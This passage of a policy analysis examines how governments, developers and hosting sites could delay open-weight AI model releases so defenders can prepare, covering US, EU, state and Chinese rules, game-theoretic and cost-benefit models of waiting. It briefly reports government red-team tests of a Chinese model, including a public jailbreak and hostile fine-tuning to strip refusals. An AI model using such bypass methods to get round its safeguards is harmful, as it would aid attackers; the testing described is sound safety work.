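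Taking part may also be less voluntary than it looks. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, notes that the order has no penalties for staying out, but warns that companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves.

The order also calls for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which may help defenders more than the review does. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check which ones are real, and decide which to fix first. A developer whose model has found hundreds of flaws needs this kind of help. The order does not limit the clearinghouse to closed models.

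### How 90 days became 30

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a draft from May with almost the same wording as the final order, except that it allowed up to 90 days, three times as long. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about losing America's lead over China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

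David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI "czar", had raised the industry's objections with Trump. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with getting the period cut to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. It also reports that he pushed for the ban on licensing, but the May draft already contained that ban in the same words, and the main change was the shorter window.

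Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft, but their paper, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, sets out the case against 90 days fairly. A developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and the government's testers at CAISI might not have enough staff. The paper cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent 90 days in review, CAISI could have had all six at once. With 30-day reviews spread evenly over the three months, it would have had about two at a time.

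That is a good argument for more testers but a weaker one for a shorter window. Nobody in these accounts worked out how long the tests would take or how long defenders would need. The 30-day figure came from a negotiation over delay, so it is poor evidence of how long a window should be.

### The August exemption

On August 4, officials showed AI companies the framework that the order had called for. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. It reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing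 three people familiar with the policy.

The framework tightens the review of closed models. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible, keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access even for their own employees. This would partly solve the problem of outside testers examining an early copy that later changes.

In practice, the exemption for open-weight models applies to American companies, because the framework depends on voluntary cooperation that Chinese developers were unlikely to offer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, correctly objects that the exemption leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but their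 developers would probably not have taken part even without it.

Outside observers explain the exemption in several ways. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to reduce security risks without losing the technology race to China, and note that open models were still less capable than the best closed ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials want more American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. These explanations are compatible, but none comes from a published government text.

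The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the same meetings that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. But the White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it included open models.

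The secrecy itself is a problem for small developers. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open weights, were at the August meetings, but Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. They could still approach CAISI, which already tests unreleased models under separate voluntary agreements with developers.

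### Early notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to open weights. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they often know before training ends, and the Commission may hear of a model months before its release.

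The Act's preamble gives one reason for early notice: compliance may be harder to secure after a model is released as open source. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, but not models that pose systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, just as developers of closed models must.

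Some open-weight models below the threshold don't qualify for the exemption either. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences with extra conditions for large users. GLM-5.3's licence probably wouldn't qualify, because it requires a security review for companies earning more than $10 billion a year.

A threshold based on computing power can also miss capable models. A common estimate of training calculations is

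6 × (parameters in use at a time) × (training tokens),

where tokens are the pieces of text that a model learns from. A model that used 40 billion parameters at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below the threshold. Yet GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through further training on an existing base, so a model's computing budget is a poor guide to what it can do. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities, but somebody has to discover those abilities first, and that may happen only after the weights are public.

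The Commission also learns little from the early notice, because the model may not exist yet. But developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later.

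A three-week delay in the paperwork does little harm for a closed model, because the developer can still act on the regulator's questions after release. With open weights, the regulator could receive the full report three weeks after its last chance to influence the release. A rule designed for open weights would set the deadline before publication, early enough for the AI Office to read the report.

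### Restricting a model that people have already downloaded

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, and order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the two-week rule sets a deadline for giving notice without requiring the developer to wait before release.

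Five days after GLM-5.3's release, people had downloaded the main model more than 94,000 times. If the Commission had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3 then, Z.ai could have closed its European service and law-abiding businesses would have stopped using the model, but a criminal with a private copy could have kept using it.

The order would still have meant that fewer new users found the model and fewer companies built products on it. A fine might also make the developer more careful next time, though it would be harder to collect from a company with no business in Europe.

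So the power is most useful before publication, as a threat. If the Commission learns of a model in March and the developer plans to publish in June, officials have three months to ask for test results and warn that they would act against a reckless release. Success depends on the Commission having staff who can judge a model quickly, and on developers knowing which results would lead it to act.

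### California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to publish information, but they can't stop a release either. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's summary.

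Those developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe any role outside testers played. SB 53 allows them to publish this on the day of release. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so it treats open and closed weights alike. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

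A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold only has to publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses. This spares start-ups the cost of a full risk report, but the danger from a downloaded model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the closest thing in American law to a ban on dangerous open-weight releases. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that provision and replaced most of the bill with rules modelled on California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

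Congress could still override the states. After the August framework came out, Enterprise DNA reported that a bipartisan bill to suspend conflicting state laws for three years had stalled in the House. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put federal oversight of frontier models under civilian control instead of leaving it largely to security agencies.

### China's rules for public services

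Chinese law gives officials more control before launch than the other rules in this section, but it applies to the service rather than the weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies are expected to complete the filing before launch. The Measures set no time limit for the review.

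The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face therefore does not trigger them, although a Chinese company that later builds a public chatbot on those weights has to file. The Measures did not require Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

The assessment is also a poor test for open-weight models. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 concentrates on training data and the service's outputs, including whether it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Because hostile fine-tuning removes refusals, a model could pass easily and still be dangerous to publish.

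### Should open weights be exempt?

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24, makes the industry's case against restricting open weights. Its more than 200 signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter stresses lower costs, more competition and customers' control of their own data. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they are released, but concludes that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights".

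That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the case for a review. A 30-day voluntary review prohibits nothing, and most of the benefits described in the letter would still come, a month later. The letter's request that governments avoid "premature restrictions" is a better argument against a mandatory wait than against early access for testers.

Competition with China is a more serious objection. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are already about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and a further month's delay would make an American open model less attractive compared with a Chinese rival that anyone can download immediately. Part of that month could overlap with the developer's own testing, so the real delay might be shorter. If an equally capable Chinese model is already public, the review could justifiably be shorter, but an American model that would be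 the first of its kind should not be exempt.

Small developers say they can't afford classified tests, secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Nolan reports a second complaint, that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved" if open ones can't be reviewed at all. Exempting small developers from review would solve the first problem but cause the second. They would be better off if review were optional and the government paid for the secure facilities.

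A capability threshold can protect most open-weight developers without a special exemption. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway. An exemption for open weights therefore affects only the models capable enough to be covered, and a review before release would be most useful for those models because no later review can change the outcome.

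But the threshold has to measure how dangerous a model is rather than how it ranks against other models. The August framework reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models, and the change that PYMNTS describes would add open models only when they reached the frontier. An open-weight model four months behind the best closed one might never meet that test, even if it were the first model anyone could download that had a dangerous hacking ability. The NSA could instead set a level of ability that stays fixed as the frontier advances. The EU's threshold is fixed, but it measures computing power when it should measure what the model can do.

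The strongest reason to be wary of adding open weights to the American framework is that its rules are not public. Officials could use secret criteria to favour large closed-model companies, and a small developer could not show it. Chilson, quoted by Mitchell, accepts that the government may need to classify its test questions but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". If the White House published the procedure, the time limits and the grounds for asking a developer to wait, open-weight developers could plan for a review and challenge one that went wrong.

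## Coordinating release across borders

People in any country can download published weights, so a rule that makes developers in one country wait does not delay a model from another. If several developers have equally capable models, attackers gain those capabilities as soon as the first developer publishes. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal testing.

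Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A minimum wait that applied only to American developers would therefore leave out the companies most likely to publish first.

### Two developers and one release date

Suppose that developers A and B, in different countries, both finish equally capable models on March 1, and that defenders need 30 days to prepare. A plans to publish on March 31 and B on March 21. Defenders have until the earlier date,

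min(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>),

which gives them 20 days. A's last ten days of waiting don't help them. If B had published on March 1, A's whole wait would have been pointless for defenders.

A's wait still helped in this example, because defenders would have had no time at all if A had published immediately. Waiting alone helps until a rival publishes, and A usually doesn't know when that will be. Even after that, it helps if A's model is the more dangerous one, since B's release gives attackers only the weaker model. A may also discover something in testing that persuades it never to publish.

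The incentives are harder to deal with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if either developer releases early, both lose 4 points through harm to their customers and damage to the industry's reputation. A developer that waits loses 1 point of income. If one developer publishes while the other waits, the first takes 2 points' worth of business from the second.

| | B waits | B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
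| **A waits** | A −1, B −1 | A −7, B −2 |
| **A publishes now** | A −2, B −7 | A −4, B −4 |

Each developer does better by doing what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to wait, A gets −1 by waiting and −2 by publishing, and if A expects B to publish, A gets −4 by publishing and −7 by waiting. Suspicion alone can therefore start a race that neither wants. A shared minimum wait would help even without penalties, because a developer that trusted the other to keep to it would have no reason to break it.

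Now suppose that publishing first takes 4 points of business instead of 2. A gets 0 by publishing while B waits, which beats the −1 it would get by waiting. A therefore publishes whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Both end up with −4 when they could have had −1. A promise is no longer enough, and the agreement needs a penalty of more than 1 point. In general, a developer whose rival is waiting will also wait if

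*h* + *p* > *g* + *c*,

where *h* is the harm an early release would do to the developer itself, *p* is the penalty for breaking the agreement, *g* is the business it would gain and *c* is the cost of waiting.

Most victims of an attack are neither the developer nor its customers, so *h* can be small even when the total harm is enormous. Two companies can therefore each have a commercial reason to race while everyone else would be far better off if they waited. This is a reason for governments to set the minimum wait, though companies can partly deter early release themselves. They publish new models several times a year, so a company that breaks a shared wait can expect its rivals to stop waiting when they release their next models.

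### What a shared minimum would need

A shared minimum wait can help even if some developers stay out. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of publishing an equally capable model during a 30-day wait. The chance that none of them does is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If four of them agree to wait and keep their word, that chance rises to 80%. The gain would be smaller if the developer that stayed out was also the most likely to publish early.

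Developers would also need to agree on when the wait starts. Outsiders can't see when a company finished its model, so the company could falsely claim to have finished it a month earlier. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, would solve much of this problem. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A developer could publish the hash of its final weights on March 1 without revealing anything useful about the model. When the weights came out on March 31, anyone could calculate the hash again and confirm that the weights were at least 30 days old. A late adjustment to the model would change the hash and restart the wait. The hash wouldn't show whether anyone had used the 30 days for testing.

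Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had leading open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable. An American proposal that restricted only Chinese models could look like an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Hedlin is probably right, but with another developer at the frontier, one more company could release a model early. More American open-weight models would therefore make the race worse unless an agreement followed. Hedlin also suggests that the United States share safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, which doesn't have this drawback.

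### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Governments already test open-weight models from other countries, but usually after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The American institute CAISI then downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The cover is dated July 8, but the assessment includes Z.ai's market value on July 17, so CAISI must have finished it at least 31 days after the release.

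CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But it was well behind the best closed models, scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But when asked to build attacks in ten tasks with no malicious wording, it never refused. Z.ai had published no hacking scores of its own for the model, so CAISI's tests gave outsiders information that the developer hadn't provided.

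CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and did no hostile fine-tuning, so it did not test the worst case. Removing the refusals would probably have made little difference to the attack-building scores, since the model didn't refuse those tasks anyway, but further training might have raised them. In biology, CAISI measured how readily and fully the model answered sensitive questions, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the safeguards were weak but doesn't show that the model knew enough to be dangerous.

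The assessment came too late for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had about six weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Since GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, Z.ai either didn't act on CAISI's finding or failed to fix the problem.

### Early access across borders

Some testers do get access to foreign models before release, as UK AISI did with several of Anthropic's closed models. Thinking Machines also gave Apollo Research, which was founded in London, early access to the open-weight model Inkling. In both cases, an American company chose to work with testers from a friendly country.

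A Chinese developer has more reason to be wary of CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. In January 2025, the department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist. Z.ai could reasonably fear that a bad test result would lead to new restrictions, and American officials might hesitate to let a blacklisted company see their secret tests.

Z.ai could avoid part of this problem by running CAISI's public tests itself. For example, it could publish its next model's score on a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a security training platform before releasing the weights. But a developer may have trained its model on the answers to public tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer could have trained on. A third country that both sides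 trust could run private tests without showing either government the other's secrets, though finding such a country may be difficult.

### Why governments hesitate to share warnings

Many governments want to know about software flaws so they can fix them, and some also use flaws for spying. A developer that warns a foreign government may therefore be helping an attacker.

Under Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 1, 2021, a company that makes network products must report a flaw in one of them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules encourage but don't require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry too. They also forbid anyone from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

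These rules cover flaws in products, not the abilities of AI models, so they don't require Z.ai to tell the ministry that its model is good at hacking. If the model finds a flaw in Firefox, Z.ai can report it to Mozilla but can't send the details to CAISI. If an American company reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the manufacturer must tell its government within two days, probably long before a fix is ready.

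Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had helped Chinese state hackers, who began using previously unknown flaws more often after it took effect. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that the ministry passed the reports to the hackers.

Chinese developers also have reasons to distrust Washington. The National Security Agency, which decides whether the American review scheme covers a model, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry ransomware used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

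The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a shorter deadline than the Chinese rule but covers fewer cases. From September 11, 2026, it requires manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They have 24 hours after learning of the attacks to send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send more detail. At least one attacker already knows about such a flaw, so the report reveals less than one under the Chinese rule. But it may still reach several governments before a fix exists, and a central collection of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves.

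A flaw that a model finds before its release doesn't trigger the European duty unless attackers are using it. During a notification window, the safest approach is to send technical details only to the company that can fix the flaw, and to tell governments what the model can do and when it will be available to download. That is enough information for defenders in every country to prepare. But foreign spies can also learn from it which company's weights are worth stealing, so the developer should secure the weights before sending the warning.

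### What governments have agreed

The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not among its ten founding members. The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published about four months earlier. Joint tests help institutes agree on methods and notice where their results differ, which would also be useful before a release. But testing a published model doesn't give institutes practice in keeping unreleased weights secure, meeting a deadline or telling a developer to wait.

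Leaders' summits have produced less on open weights. *Beyond the Binary* reports that 64 signatories at the Paris summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI in a declaration that didn't address the particular problems of advanced models. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

The most relevant agreement is between the United States and China, which plan to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xi Jinping met Trump during a visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the reporting channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) confirms both and gives November as the date of the next exchange.

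Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify an alert. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments also haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

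On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these practices wouldn't commit either country to testing a particular model or waiting for the results before its release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more definite agreement that humans should always take part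 in military decisions that use AI, but this does not affect when companies publish weights.

An incident channel would normally report things that had already gone wrong, but for open weights an alert is useful earlier, when a developer decides to publish a model with a dangerous ability. The two governments could agree to treat such a plan as an incident that must be reported a set number of days before publication. That would be easier than agreeing on a minimum wait, since neither side would have to delay a release or reveal how its tests work. The leaders have another chance to discuss it in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

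### Export controls

Without an agreement, governments can try to restrict what crosses their borders, and the websites that host models can restrict what they distribute. The effect of either restriction depends heavily on whether the weights are already public.

| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Can slow a foreign developer's training, but not set its release date | Can raise the cost of running the model on a large scale |
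| Export licences for weights | Can delay developers that the government controls | Can't recall copies |
| Sanctions on foreign models | May deter developers that want customers abroad | Can discourage businesses from using the model |
| Checks by hosting sites | Can delay publication on those sites | Can remove copies from those sites |

The June 2026 export controls on two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, applied to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

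*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere. The two developers face the same problem when customers can switch to a rival's model. The controls still took effect because Anthropic could turn off its own service.

The United States could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. However, a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones, and the government withdrew the whole rule that May. A licence would let officials control the release date, but only for developers within American jurisdiction. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push users towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress, though this objection is stronger against a ban than against a wait of a few weeks.

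Other proposals target Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Bessent has called sanctions "on the table". Lawfare also mentions proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested restrictions to punish Chinese developers for allegedly training on the output of American models. As a punishment for copying, such restrictions give a developer no reason to delay a release, but they could have some effect beforehand if officials said clearly that a developer could avoid them by testing its model and waiting.

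Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them in the right places. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a developer needs them long before it has anything to publish. AsiaOne reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such controls may lengthen the diffusion lag and give defenders more time to prepare. But Z.ai built GLM-5.3 while on the American blacklist, and a chip shortage doesn't make a developer delay the release of a finished model.

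### Hosting sites

Developers mostly publish weights through a few large sites. Hugging Face is the main one outside China, and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is its Chinese counterpart. Chinese developers often use both. A rule that both sites adopted would therefore affect most releases inside and outside China without a treaty.

Hugging Face has long scanned uploaded files for malicious code, which protects the downloader's computer but doesn't test what a model can do. It also lets publishers require users to get approval before downloading a model. To create a safety window, hosting sites like this one would have to hold back a very capable new model until its developer had provided test results and a set number of days had passed.

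If hosting sites asked for safety test results before making a model public, they would prevent careless releases more effectively than determined ones. Microsoft's team might have noticed the missing test for WizardLM-2 if Hugging Face had asked for the result. But developers that disliked the sites' rules could post a torrent link on social media, which is how the French developer Mistral released a model in December 2023. They would lose some convenience and publicity, and avoiding that loss may be enough reason for a company to wait a week, but probably not three months.

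Like developers, hosting sites face competitive pressure not to wait. If Hugging Face required a 30-day wait and ModelScope didn't, developers could publish on ModelScope first, and people everywhere could copy the files from there. Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, also makes the open-weight Qwen models, so it would be applying a waiting rule to its own models as well as its rivals'.

Hosting sites can remove a model after publication, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model trained on offensive forum posts. Removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and it makes the model harder to get for researchers such as those at CAISI. Sites might do more good by removing versions with the safeguards stripped out, because casual misusers may not know how to make such versions themselves.

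The two hosting sites could also help enforce a shared minimum safety window. A developer would register the hash of its finished model with both sites, which would accept the weights only after the agreed number of days. The sites would not hold the weights during the window, since holding them early would create another opportunity for a leak.

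## Calculating how long to wait

Hosting sites could enforce a minimum wait, but somebody would first have to choose its length. Since the 2000s, economists have studied the related question of how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a software flaw secret while the vendor writes a fix.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between a coordinator and a vendor. The coordinator sets a date for publishing the flaw, aiming to keep total harm low, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor pays the whole cost of hurrying but bears only part of its users' losses, so without the threat of publication it usually patches later than would be best for everyone. The best deadline therefore lies between immediate publication, which leaves users without a fix, and permanent secrecy, which removes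 that pressure on the vendor. More time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

Software vendors seem to patch flaws faster when the flaws are made public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) compared patching times using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports a similar effect. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors.

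These records are at least 20 years old. They also don't come from an experiment, so the flaws that people published at once may have differed from the ones they kept secret. Publishing a flaw can lead to a faster patch, but attackers can use the flaw until the patch arrives.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds a hacker who must spend resources to search for new flaws, and users who may not install an update. Disclosure can then be the best policy only if searching takes few resources. AI is reducing the resources needed, which strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, but not for releasing the model that makes them easier to find.

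Publishing weights creates a danger instead of speeding up a repair, so an open-weight developer needs to know how much protection another day of waiting would add.

### A formula for the best wait

The illustration below comes from no published study, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a developer has tested an open-weight model, intends to publish it, and has told defenders what it can do. If the developer waited forever, the defenders' work would prevent harm worth *D* points. They make the easiest and most valuable repairs first, so by day *t* they have secured

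*D*(1 − e<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>).

The time constant *k* measures how slowly the benefit arrives. Defenders have about 63% of it after *k* days and 86% after 2*k*.

Each day of waiting does *c* points of harm, because people can't yet use the weights. There is also a daily chance *h* that someone leaks them. A leak ends the wait and does *L* points more harm than an orderly release on the same day would have.

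Every morning, the developer can publish or wait one more day. The best date follows in four steps.

1. On day *t*, the benefit still to come is *D*e<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>. About 1/*k* of that arrives in the next day, so waiting gains (*D*/*k*)e<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>.
2. Waiting that day costs *c*, plus an average of *hL* for the risk of a leak.
3. The gain shrinks every day while the cost stays the same. The developer should therefore publish on the day *T* when they are equal: (*D*/*k*)e<sup>−*T*/*k*</sup> = *c* + *hL*.
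4. Rearranging gives e<sup>*T*/*k*</sup> = *D* / (*k*(*c* + *hL*)), and taking logarithms gives

*T* = *k* ln(*D* / (*k*(*c* + *hL*))).

If the logarithm is negative, even the first day of waiting costs more than it gains, and the best wait is zero.

Software engineers have used the same formula, without the leak term, for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates Goel and Okumoto's 1981 rule for how long to test a program before releasing it as (1/*b*) ln(*ab*/*C*<sub>r</sub>). Here *a* is the expected number of faults, *b* is the rate at which testers find each one, and *C*<sub>r</sub> is the daily cost of testing divided by the saving from fixing a fault before release instead of after.

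### Three cases

In each case, the full benefit is 100 points and a day of waiting costs one point.

| Case | *k* | *hL* | Best wait | Benefit secured by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repairs, no extra harm from a leak | 20 days | 0 | 32 days | 80% |
| Fast repairs, harmful leak | 20 days | 1 | 18 days | 60% |
| Slow repairs, no extra harm from a leak | 60 days | 0 | 31 days | 40% |

An *hL* of 1 could mean a 1% daily chance of a leak that does 100 points of extra harm. Twenty organisations holding copies would produce that 1% chance at the invented leak rate in the earlier secrecy formula. This risk doubles the daily loss from waiting and shortens the best wait by 14 days. If only five organisations held copies, the best wait would be 28 days, so a developer that guards its weights well can wait longer.

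The chance of a leak affects the best waiting time only because a leak does extra harm, *L*. If *L* is zero, a leak only brings the release forward. The best plan is then to wait 32 days however likely a leak is, because publishing early on purpose would give up the rest of the wait for certain. The leak of Llama 3.1 405B probably did little extra harm, since it came a day before the planned release. A leak during testing could do far more, because the tests might have persuaded the developer never to publish.

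The same reasoning applies to a rival that might publish an equally capable model. That possibility lowers the expected value of waiting, but it gives the developer a reason to publish sooner only if publishing second would itself do harm. Losing customers would harm the developer but may not matter to the public.

In the third case, repairs take three times as long as in the first, yet the best wait is a day shorter. When repairs are slow, each day of waiting adds less protection. The first day gains five points with a *k* of 20 but only 1.7 with a *k* of 60. To secure 80% of the benefit in the slow case, the developer would have to wait 97 days and lose 97 points to gain 80, which is worse than publishing immediately. Even the best wait of 31 days leaves a net gain of only nine points, compared with 48 in the fast case.

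When *D* is 100 and *c* is 1, the best wait is at most 37 days, whatever the value of *k*. Only a large benefit justifies a long wait. If *D* were 200 in the slow case, the best wait would be 72 days.

The developer can also try to reduce *k*, for instance by paying people to check findings and write fixes. Cutting *k* from 60 to 30 lengthens the best wait only from 31 days to 36, but raises the net gain from nine points to 34, before subtracting the cost of the help.

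A result of zero doesn't mean that a model is safe to publish. The formula assumes that the developer will publish eventually, and it leaves out any harm that preparation can't prevent. For a dangerous biological ability, it might produce a very short optimal wait even when the right decision is to keep the weights private.

The smooth curve also overstates the benefit of short windows. Fixes take time to write and deliver, so users may get no protection for the first couple of weeks. Suppose that no fixes arrive for 14 days and the benefit then follows the same curve. With fast repairs, the developer should wait 46 days. With slow repairs, it should not wait at all, because the loss from 14 days of waiting without any benefit exceeds the nine points it could gain. A two-week window would be a mistake in both cases, since it would end just as the benefit began.

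### Published models of the release decision

Two papers from July 2026 use more elaborate models. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. A defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users take another nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

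This difference explains the paper's most useful result, that defenders benefit from getting a stronger model first. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Mythos at the same time, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving Mythos to defenders while attackers still had Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. The best head start was 24 weeks.

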